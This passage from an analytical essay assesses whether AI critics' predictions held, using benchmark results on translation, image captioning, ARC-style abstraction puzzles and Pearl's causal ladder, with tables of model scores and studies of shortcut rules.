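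Kim and colleagues found a cruder fault in these scores. They changed names in the human translations, for example replacing an obscure painter's name with Pablo Picasso's, and then scored machine translations against the altered versions. A machine translation should score lower when the version it is compared with is wrong. Two older measures gave a higher score at least 95% of the time, and the two best measures still did so about a quarter of the time.

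### Sentences that still defeat the models

Average scores can hide the kind of failure Mitchell and Hofstadter had in mind. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that people wrote to defeat current systems. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry*, a word for female nurses. The clue to their sex is in the same sentence, and using it requires only knowing that men hold men's records.

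Each example comes with rules describing the mistake to look for, and a language model checks translations against them. On the 911 text examples chosen for scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which model did the checking, and Google Translate passed less than 4%. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if most of the systems they tried had failed it, so these figures don't show how often translations go wrong in ordinary use.

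The gap was much smaller when people judged the results. Twenty-two bilingual annotators rated translations of 317 of the examples without seeing the rules, and gave the human versions an average of 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. When they saw the rules, the average for the human versions rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1. So even on sentences written to defeat machines, bilingual readers often did not mind the mistakes much until they saw the rules. But the contributors had written both the human translations and the rules, which gives the human versions an advantage.

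The models' average pass rate also rose from 7.2% to 89.8% when they were given the rules before translating. Part of this rise is unsurprising because some rules give away the answer, for instance by saying that *babka* means a pastry. But the rise also suggests that the models could usually produce the right translation and had failed to detect the problem. When they wrote their own rules first, their pass rate was only 12.9%.

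If so, the best translations may come from people and machines together. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic scorer to rank that year's WMT entries. Translations that a person made by correcting a draft had an average rank of 1.3, while those a person wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. This is weak evidence, because automatic scores can mislead in the way Mitchell described.

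### The verdicts on translation

The status reports *held*. Mitchell, Wooldridge, and Marcus and Davis showed errors in the products of their day, and even a critic of Hofstadter agreed that these products were worse than good human translators.

As a forecast about translation, Wooldridge's "nowhere near solved" *partly held*. Within about five years of his book, machines overtook WMT's professional translators on news, social media posts and simple fiction in several widely used languages. By 2025 they had not done so in Icelandic, Estonian or Japanese, and in 2026 they still missed obvious clues in unusual sentences.

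Wooldridge's claim about method failed, although he hedged it with "I think" and "I suspect". The models that beat professional translators still use deep learning, and nobody gave them an explicit store of facts about candles or French kings. They learned such facts from more training data, though not mainly from what Wooldridge called "boring French novels". Size was not the only change, since developers also added new kinds of training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the text before translating it. But these additions are not as dramatic as deep learning itself. Someone could defend Wooldridge by saying that he meant Proust specifically, and results on WMT's amateur story can't settle whether he was right about that.

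Marcus and Davis's prediction that such errors would continue *partly held*. The nurses example closely resembles the electrician example, and every model shown got it wrong, but mistakes like this have become much rarer in ordinary text. It is also unclear whether the "basic nature of the algorithm" has changed. Current models are still neural networks that learn from examples, but they no longer work one sentence at a time or learn only from translated documents.

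Mitchell thought the programs failed because they had no rich model of the world. That was a reasonable diagnosis of a program that translated a restaurant bill as a piece of legislation. Translations alone can't settle whether it applies to today's models, because a good translation could come from a model of the world or from a very large number of learned associations. Mitchell did not say that a network could never acquire such a model.

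### What is going on in a photograph

Mitchell and Wooldridge both treated picture captioning as a version of the translation problem. In Show and Tell, the captioning system Mitchell describes, one network turned an image into numbers and another turned the numbers into a sentence. The captions were fluent, but the system often named the wrong object or described an implausible action.

Wooldridge gave Microsoft's CaptionBot a photograph of his late grandfather-in-law with Matt Smith, who played the lead in the television series *Doctor Who*. CaptionBot returned the caption "I think it's Matt Smith standing posing for a picture and they seem", followed by two smiley faces. Wooldridge then wrote that a person might say Smith is in costume, so he is probably filming, that the rolled-up paper in his pocket is likely to be a script, and that the paper cup suggests a tea break. The person might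 also identify the blue box behind the two men as the Doctor's time machine and conclude that there must be a film crew nearby.

CaptionBot's reply gave only the actor's name and pose, so the status report *held*. The training data probably explains much of this limitation. A program trained on pictures with short captions gets few examples of people inferring a tea break from a paper cup. A language model that also takes images can draw on what it has learned from text about film sets and *Doctor Who*.

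OpenAI announced GPT-4, a model that can describe pictures, three years after Wooldridge's book, and people now routinely ask AI assistants to explain their photographs. His implied forecast that this was far off has therefore probably failed. But everyday use doesn't show how often the assistants' descriptions are wrong, and a wrong description, such as one of a tea break that never happened, can be as fluent as a correct one.

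Wooldridge published the answer alongside the photograph, so altered versions would be a better test, as with the wallet story. If the blue box were removed and the man held a microphone instead of a cup, the explanation should no longer mention a tea break or a film set. Markers should also compare the models' answers with people's, without knowing which are which.

Wooldridge also said that understanding the picture involves memories, such as watching the programme with one's parents, and that CaptionBot had no experience of the world. He didn't say what a machine without such memories would fail to do, so this part of his claim can't be scored.

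### Interesting stories

Writing interesting stories is the vaguest of Wooldridge's tasks. His claim *held* as a status report, since GPT-2 in 2019 drifted off topic or contradicted itself within a few paragraphs. As a forecast, it *cannot be scored* as worded, because Wooldridge doesn't specify who has to find the stories interesting. A parent who wants a new bedtime story every night and the editor of a literary magazine could reasonably disagree about the same story.

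Blind comparisons, in which readers don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a text, can settle narrower claims. They remove any prejudice a label might cause, but the result still depends on the setup. A machine's best story out of fifty has a better chance than its first attempt, and an amateur is easier to beat than a published novelist. Casual readers and experienced editors may also want different things from a story. A claim that could be scored would have to specify how the machine's story is chosen, whose writing it is compared with, and who judges. The standard of a Pulitzer-worthy book in Marcus's bet with Brundage comes closer, because the prize has judges and past winners, and AI has not met it.

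## Analogies and abstract puzzles: Melanie Mitchell

The hamburger story was one example of a wider problem, which Mitchell takes up in the last part of her book, "The Barrier of Meaning". The title comes from a remark by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever crash through that barrier. It separates programs that produce suitable output from people, who understand the situation the output is about. Someone who understands the scene in the restaurant can say what probably led up to it and what is likely to happen next. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records Mitchell's tentative view that intelligence involves a model of oneself and one's surroundings, which one can run as a simulation to make predictions.

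Nearly every new situation differs from past ones, so a model built from past experience is useful only if it carries over despite the differences. This is why Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, calls abstraction and analogy key to how people learn, reason and adapt what they know to new domains. Making an analogy means noticing that two situations are alike in some way that matters, as Levesque's driver in the white-out does by remembering the news story. Abstraction means keeping what the two situations share and dropping the rest.

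Mitchell thought the AI systems of 2019 had no general ability of this kind, and she gave no date for when they might acquire it. She did address when machines would match human intelligence in general, repeating the advice of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to take your estimate, double it, triple it and quadruple it.

She also warned that a program can be right for the wrong reason. Will Landecker, one of her students, trained a network to pick out photographs that contained animals. It did well, but partly by relying on blurred backgrounds, which are common in photographs of animals. Much of Mitchell's research since the book has been about whether language models do something similar.

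### If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?

Most people answer ijl. They notice that abc is a run of consecutive letters and that only the last letter changed, from c to the next letter in the alphabet, so they change k to l. But other rules fit the example just as well. "Replace the last letter with d" gives ijd, and "replace every c with d" leaves ijk unchanged. People find these answers silly because they depend on accidental details of the example.

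A slightly harder version uses iijjkk. The rule "change the last letter to the next one" gives iijjkl, but many people prefer iijjll because they now treat each pair as a single unit. Hofstadter and Mitchell introduced these puzzles to test computer models of analogy, and they were mainly interested in this sort of redescription. Mitchell's program, Copycat, could do it, but only for strings of letters and only with concepts she had built in, such as "successor" and "group".

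In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) wrote a new set of letter-string problems and gave them to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall, although nobody had trained it to solve analogies. It also did well on problems that carried a rule over from letters to real-world concepts, though its performance varied with the type of change.

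The alphabet appears in order all over the web, so a model may learn that l follows k without learning much about what "comes next" means in general. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 with larger steps between letters and then with a made-up alphabet. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on most types of problem, while people's stayed high. GPT-3's accuracy fell less on problems that only involved deleting a repeated letter or putting given letters in order, which don't require finding a new letter.

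Lewis and Mitchell tested people, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. For example, if e and m swap places, the order runs "j k l e n". If abc becomes abd, then jkl should become jke, but a solver who is repeating a habit rather than applying the general idea will answer jkm. People coped with changes like these, but neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 did so reliably.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered both critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did much better on the shuffled problems. This is a good reply, because a person who loses their place in a list isn't necessarily bad at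 analogies, and a model that can write the correct procedure has presumably found the rule. It is weaker for GPT-3, which the original result was about and which could not run code. GPT-3's ability looks real but narrower than the comparison with students suggested.

### From Bongard problems to coloured grids

The visual puzzles in Mitchell's book come from the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. A Bongard problem has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two groups. For example, the shapes on the left might be large and those on the right small, or a dot might be inside a figure on one side and outside it on the other. Models that take images have done poorly on these problems, but according to several studies they have more trouble seeing the drawings than reasoning about them.

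In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher, published a similar test that a computer can mark. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet meant the puzzles to need only basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

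Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) then made an easier set, organised by concept, in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and wrote 30 test grids for each. Testing a concept in many different settings makes it harder to succeed by luck. Later that year, Mitchell (2023) reported on the text and image versions of GPT-4 in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, and concluded that "a large gap in basic abstract reasoning" remained between people and the best AI.

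That gap began to close quickly. The best entry in a 2024 contest on the original ARC puzzles scored about 54%. In December, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a different hidden set with a small amount of computation and 88% with a large amount. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set. That month Mitchell published a blog post titled *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, and her research group spent part of the following year trying to answer that question.

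### Right grids from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave the 480 ConceptARC grids to three models and asked each for its rule as well as its answer. They compared the models' rules with those people had written in the 2023 study. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

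In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear and everything between them stays. A person and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote almost exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two on the list. This happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 removed all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

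Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colour codes that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer on the test grid, but it would not work for every row. In an invented row coded 2, 5, 8, the rule correctly returns 5. If the row were 5, 2, 8, it would still return 5, although the middle colour would be 2.

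These are the percentages of correct grids at medium reasoning effort:

| Solver | Grid as numbers | Grid as an image | Image, with Python tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

o3 therefore beat people on accuracy when it got the grids as numbers. But in a version of that test with Python tools, where it scored 75.6%, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The models also wrote about cells, rows and values more than people did, and less about objects and shapes.

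The figures of 27% and 7% may overstate the difference between o3 and people. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. People got the right grid by the intended rule about 54% of the time if none of those unclassified rules was the intended one, and about 68% if all of them were. The same calculation gives 55% for o3, so it was between level with people and 13 points behind.

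The comparison also favours people because they saw pictures, which have no colour codes to sort, while the models saw numbers. Nobody has tested what rules people would write if they had to work from the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that others had used high scores on the same numerical grids to argue that models reason as people do, an argument the study's results do undermine.

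A model's stated rule may also not be how it got its answer. Beger and colleagues checked this and found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. On the image puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% but drew the correct grid for only 29.2%, so accuracy there made it look worse at abstraction than it was.

### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet's test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has had two successors. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs them, reports its main scores on unpublished puzzles. The rules in ARC-AGI-2 are harder to find, but at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average person's score as 60%.

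ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, discover what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to later levels. ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March, reporting scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
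| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best frontier model | 0.26% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The December 2025 score is from the organisation's 2025 ARC Prize results, and the November 2026 scores of 95.8% and 100% are from the ARC Prize leaderboard. The 70.3% score is from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that also lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on the standard setup, with 81.2%.

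The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. The model isn't given the rules of the game in either setup, so the adapted score is a fair measure of whether it can work them out. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and shows that GPT-6.2 Astra still scores much lower when it has to decide what to write down.

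### Whether so many right answers could come from shortcuts

A model that solves nearly every new puzzle is less likely to be relying on shortcuts, because a rule based on accidental features of the puzzles should fail when those features change, as Gemini's rule about sizes and colour codes did. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 4.2% of ARC-AGI-2. If shortcuts give a wrong answer one time in three, which is only a guess, it could have used them on at most about 13% of the puzzles. o3 got almost a quarter of ConceptARC wrong, so it could have used them on a much larger share.

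That reasoning is flawed, though, because a shortcut that exploits something common to the whole test might never fail on it. All the standard grids use the same numbers for colours, and in preliminary experiments Beger and colleagues found signs that models had overfitted to this encoding on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Researchers have also built several programs that generate thousands of ARC-style puzzles, so developers could give a model far more practice than any person gets. A model could therefore become specialised in the format even though hidden puzzles prevent it from memorising answers.

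The game results are harder to explain away, because a player who misunderstands a game should waste moves. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it had made up. When it could also run code, it built simulations of some games and checked their predictions against what happened. These simulations are close to the model that generates predictions in Mitchell's description of intelligence, although they cover only very small worlds.

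Earlier models had failed these games in much the way Mitchell would have expected. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that had scored under 1%. The models often noticed an action's immediate effect but missed the general rule behind it.

Smaller models still have this trouble on grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on Mitchell's 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the usual three or so. They tested only models with publicly downloadable weights, which were well behind the leading models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

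The last figure is low partly because the marking is strict. A solver who always knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten, on average, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. If Qwen's correct answers had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles, so it had evidently found a working rule for some of them. Its low scores on certain concepts are more worrying. It scored 83% on puzzles about centres but only 33% on counting and 36% on "same and different", and judging whether two things are the same is fundamental to analogy.

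Mondorf and colleagues also measured how often the networks' internal representations were more similar for two puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two puzzles with different operations. By chance this would happen half the time. In the middle of Qwen's network it happened 73% of the time, and nearly 72% after they matched the puzzles for visual appearance. The network therefore seems to represent something like "move the object" across puzzles that look quite different. When they grouped the puzzles by Mitchell's concepts instead, the figure was 64.5%. They caution that they have not shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers.

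On puzzles, the reply to Mitchell is now stronger than her objection, at least for the best models. A model relying on shortcuts would need an odd collection of them to solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 and also play unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. Beyond puzzles, her objection still mostly holds. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the 2025 study with a model from late 2026, using recoloured grids and pictures as well as the standard numbers.

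### Scoring Mitchell's claims

Mitchell's description of AI in 2019 was accurate. No system at the time could form abstractions and analogies across different domains, and even GPT-3, a year later, had trouble with letter-string analogies when the alphabet was changed. Her 2023 statement about GPT-4 came too late to count among the book's claims. It was also accurate, but it went out of date faster, since o3 had passed the human average on Chollet's puzzles thirteen months later.

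Mitchell's view that human-level AI was far away *cannot be scored* in full yet. It did not fail, because no such system existed within five years of her book's publication. It will count as partly held if one arrives before October 2029 and as held otherwise. She made no separate forecast for abstract puzzles, on which machines reached human scores in December 2024, five years and two months after the book came out. A claim that this ability was far off would therefore have partly held, by two months.

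The claim that right answers can come from shortcuts *held*, and it is the best supported of the three. Mitchell's group found that about a quarter of the correct answers from a then-leading model relied on shortcuts. Because the claim is only that this can happen, it would remain true even if the models of late 2026 always used the intended rule.

It is harder to judge whether models have crossed the barrier of meaning. Mitchell came closest to naming a required ability when she said machines would need to apply what they know to unfamiliar situations, and models now do this within puzzles and games. In a book review for the TLS (2025), she called it indisputable that language models generate language at a human level, and accepted that they have captured something of its semantics. She still doubted that they have minds, writing that ChatGPT arguably has no sense of self, motivations, feelings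 or memory of its own experiences.

A program could lack everything on Mitchell's list and still get the waitress's bill right. It would be a little unfair to say that she has therefore moved the barrier, because she was answering the book under review, which argued that language models are minds. She also confined her doubts to today's models and treated whether any machine could ever think as a separate question. But nothing on her list, except perhaps memory, is an ability that a test could measure. Insofar as the barrier means that inner kind of understanding, the claim *cannot be scored*.

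## Cause, effect and what would have happened otherwise: Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie

Mitchell wanted machines to have a model of the world that they could run like a simulation, but she didn't say which questions the model should answer. Pearl and Mackenzie were more specific in *The Book of Why*. They sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which they called the Ladder of Causation, and put the learning machines of their day on the lowest. Following Alan Turing, they judged a thinker by the questions it can answer, which makes their claims easier to check than claims about understanding.

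### Seeing, doing and imagining

The lowest level, seeing, covers questions about what one observation reveals about another. A shop manager might ask how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to also buy dental floss, and the shop's records are enough to answer that. At the middle level, doing, the manager asks what will happen to floss sales if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. At the top level, imagining, the manager asks whether a customer who bought toothpaste yesterday would still have bought it at twice the price. Questions like this are counterfactual, meaning they suppose something contrary to what happened.

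Pearl and Mackenzie's main example is an execution. A court gives the order, a captain signals, and two soldiers, A and B, shoot. The soldiers fire only on the signal and never miss, and either shot would kill the prisoner. In a diagram of the story, arrows run from the court to the captain, from the captain to each soldier, and from each soldier to the prisoner's death.

Someone who sees A fire can work out that B fired too, because A fires only on the captain's signal. This inference is only seeing, since A's shot does not cause B's.

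Now suppose A decides to fire without waiting for the signal. The prisoner still dies, but A's shot is no longer evidence that the captain signalled, so B probably did not fire. A computer can work this out by deleting the arrow from the captain to A, setting A to "fired" and leaving the rest of the diagram alone.

The counterfactual question is whether the prisoner, who is already dead, would have lived if A had refused to shoot. The death shows that the captain signalled. The computer keeps that fact, deletes the arrow into A and sets A to "did not fire". B still shoots, so the prisoner still dies.

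A reporter who attended hundreds of these executions could not answer the last two questions from the records alone. Each day, either everything from the order to the death happened or none of it did, and the records would look the same if A's rifle were loaded with blanks.

### The same price rise, seen and made

In a Wall Street Journal article about the ladder, an automated shop manager called Charlie raises the price of toothpaste, and sales of toothpaste, floss and cookies all fall. Charlie did not take into account that the previous manager changed prices only when competitors did.

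Invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Suppose that rival shops charge a high price on half of all days, and that the old manager matched them 90% of the time. The share of regular customers who buy toothpaste depends on both prices:

| | Rivals' price high | Rivals' price low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop's price high | 80% | 10% |
| Shop's price low | 90% | 80% |

In the old records, rivals also charged high prices on 90% of the days when the shop did. The share of customers who bought on those days was therefore 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%. On days when the shop was cheap it was 81%, so a high price seems to lower the share by eight percentage points. But if Charlie charges the high price every day, rivals will match it only half the time, and the share will fall to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%. If Charlie always charges the low price, the share will be 85%, so the high price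 actually lowers it by 40 points.

Pearl writes the chance of Y after seeing X as P(Y | X), and the chance of Y after someone makes X happen as P(Y | do(X)). The "do" is called the do-operator. If Z is the rivals' price, which affects both the shop's price and its sales, the two calculations are:

- P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z | X)
- P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z)

Each sum runs over the possible values of Z. They differ only because seeing a high price changes the odds that rivals are expensive, while setting one does not. The do-formula gives the right answer here because the rivals' price is the only common cause of the shop's price and its sales. Charlie would have to know that already, because the sales records do not rule out other common causes.

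### What the theorem rules out

Pearl and Mackenzie wrote that the three levels are provably different. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). They use a structural causal model to describe a system. The model consists of variables, a rule that sets each variable from its causes and outside influences, and probabilities for those influences. They assume that there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and that no variable causes itself, even indirectly.

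According to the theorem, for almost every such system there is another that matches it on every fact at one level but differs from it at a higher level. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. So even unlimited data from one level generally do not settle questions at a higher level.

In one of their examples, half of all patients take a treatment and half of all patients recover, but recovery is unrelated to whether they took it. These facts fit equally well whether the treatment does nothing or would raise recovery from 50% to 75% if everyone took it. The second case is possible if the patients it would cure happen to be among those who don't take it.

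Another example involves the third level. Of the patients who took a certain drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But survival would be only 25% if everyone had to take the drug, and 40% if nobody could. Doctors had been prescribing it for a symptom found only in patients with natural resistance to the disease, and the drug harmed everyone else. Of the patients who died untreated, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment can measure this 2% directly, because patients who have died can't then be given the drug.

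Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, it is possible to learn about causes by observation. Researchers often do so by adding assumptions, as in the shop example, but the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the data.

### From a theorem to a forecast

In a working draft of the book's first chapter that Pearl has posted online, which may differ slightly from the printed text, Pearl and Mackenzie wrote that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions". In parentheses, they limit this claim to systems that use only first-level data and have no causal model. With those conditions, the claim is little more than the theorem applied to a neural network.

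Elsewhere in the chapter they dropped the conditions and wrote that passively collected data cannot answer questions about interventions, "no matter how big the data or how deep your neural network". Pearl (2018) similarly listed seven tasks as beyond the reach of systems that learn associations. On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Pearl said he had answered "in the negative" the question of whether fitting data could ever give machines these abilities.

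This is a forecast about what networks would be able to do, and it assumes that the training data record only what happened, which the theorem does not establish. That was a reasonable description of sales records or labelled photographs, which were typical training data when Pearl and Mackenzie were writing.

Text is different because in much of it people describe experiments, give instructions, or argue about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A language model learns purely by association, from which words tend to follow which. But it can learn that glasses break when dropped, without ever dropping one, because people who have dropped glasses wrote about it.

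Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. One of their examples is the finding that countries which eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. National wealth probably explains both. Nobody could learn this from a table of chocolate consumption and prizes alone, but a language model trained on an article about the finding may be able to repeat the explanation. Formally, they describe a second causal model whose variables are facts about the first, so observing the second answers questions about interventions in the first.

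Pearl accepted the point. He had earlier called large models "castles in the air" on social media. But he told his co-author, in an interview in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had not considered that the training text might contain causal information.

Pearl had also tried the firing squad puzzle on ChatGPT. At first it digressed about the danger of shooting people, but after several prompts it explained that the prisoner would have died anyway because either soldier's shot was enough, an answer Pearl graded A+. The book had been out for five years by then, so ChatGPT may have been trained on discussions of the puzzle. Pearl still thought it had no causal model. He predicted that if someone gave it a problem with the same structure about inoculations, they would have to start prompting from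 scratch, because "it won't generalize".

Today's models are even further from passive observation, because reinforcement learning trains them on the results of their own actions. Pearl told Mackenzie that this puts a machine at "level one and three-fourths". Agents that run programs and look at the results also experiment, though mostly on software.

### What the models can answer

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on identifying which of two things causes the other, answering counterfactual questions, and finding the causes of particular events. A model can often answer the first kind of question by recalling facts from its training text, such as that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Good scores on such questions count against the forecast, but they don't show whether a model can work out a causal answer that wasn't in that text.

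Zhijing Jin and collaborators built two benchmarks that year to test this. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, whose variables are just letters. For each question, the model reads which letters correlate and which are independent, then judges whether a given causal conclusion must follow. For example, suppose A and B both correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. Then A and B must both be causes of C. A model has no facts to remember about A, B and C, so it has to reason.

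None of the 17 models Jin and colleagues tested did well. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed conclusions, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. Fine-tuning raised one older model's score to 94.7, but it fell to 55.5 when they reworded the conclusions and to 67.9 when they used letters from the other end of the alphabet to name the variables. The model had evidently learned the style of the questions more than the logic. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than conventional models on this test.

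The other benchmark, CLadder, has 10,112 yes-or-no questions spread across Pearl's three levels. Each question supplies a causal story and the probabilities needed for the calculation. Some stories are ordinary, some contradict common sense, and some use nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet". Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, ran two fairly small reasoning models on the whole set and compared them with GPT-4's results from 2023. These are the percentages correct:

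| Model | Seeing | Doing | Imagining | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, plain question | 63.0 | 62.8 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4, told to follow formal causal steps | 83.4 | 67.5 | 62.1 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 90.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 93.8 | 89.8 | 71.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 after debating with DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 89.4 |

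Three trained graduate students got 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions. The models' scores fall from left to right, as one would expect from Pearl's ladder, though higher-level questions may also need longer calculations.

For example, one debate was about whether talent affects hard work, given that the two have a correlation of −0.66 among students admitted to elite institutions. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered yes. Qwen3 pointed out that either quality can get a student admitted, so admitted students who lack one tend to have the other, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to no.

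CLadder is a limited test, however. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that every question supplies the causal structure and the numbers. A model therefore only has to do the calculation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether coffee causes heart disease supplies neither the structure nor the numbers. CLadder had also been public for more than a year when the two reasoning models came out, so Vamosi could not rule out that they had trained on it.

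*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested several frontier models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing and 29 to 44 points below their CLadder scores. A simple classifier that used only superficial features of the wording scored 79.1%.

According to the study, this is evidence that success on CLadder depends on patterns peculiar to CLadder. That may be right, but scores this close to 50% are suspicious. A model that can reason even roughly about counterfactuals should get enough of the easier questions right to score above chance. Something about CounterBench's format or answer key may be lowering every model's score in the same way. Someone should check a sample of the questions by hand, and have people answer them, before drawing strong conclusions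 from these scores.

### Repeating facts or applying a method

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only when the fact was in its training text. In their view, models are "causal parrots" that produce text about causes without having a causal model. The conjecture would explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since their training text also contains false statements.

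Nonsense words are a good way to test whether a model can only repeat facts, because no text contains facts about zory and gwet. Such a model should do much worse on nonsense questions than on ordinary ones, but Qwen3 got 83.1% of the nonsense questions on CLadder right and 85.0% of the ordinary ones. With plain questions, GPT-4 got 63.1% of the nonsense ones right and 62.3% of the ordinary ones. Zečević and colleagues found something similar in a small experiment with short causal chains. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about made-up things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and made its only two mistakes on questions that included real things.

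Models therefore do more than repeat facts. They could be repeating a method, since textbooks explain how to do these calculations and CLadder's questions follow templates, but applying a textbook method to new numbers isn't reciting. Pearl's own computer would also answer the firing-squad questions by following a fixed procedure. It matters more whether the method still works when the wording changes. Models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause failed that test, and the CounterBench scores, if sound, suggest that frontier models fail it too.

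Pearl predicted that ChatGPT would not generalise from the firing squad to inoculations. The same results make that prediction look doubtful for newer models, since by 2025 a small model could answer questions about the same causal structures almost equally well whether the words were familiar or not. Pearl was describing something slightly different, though, which was carrying a lesson over from one problem to the next.

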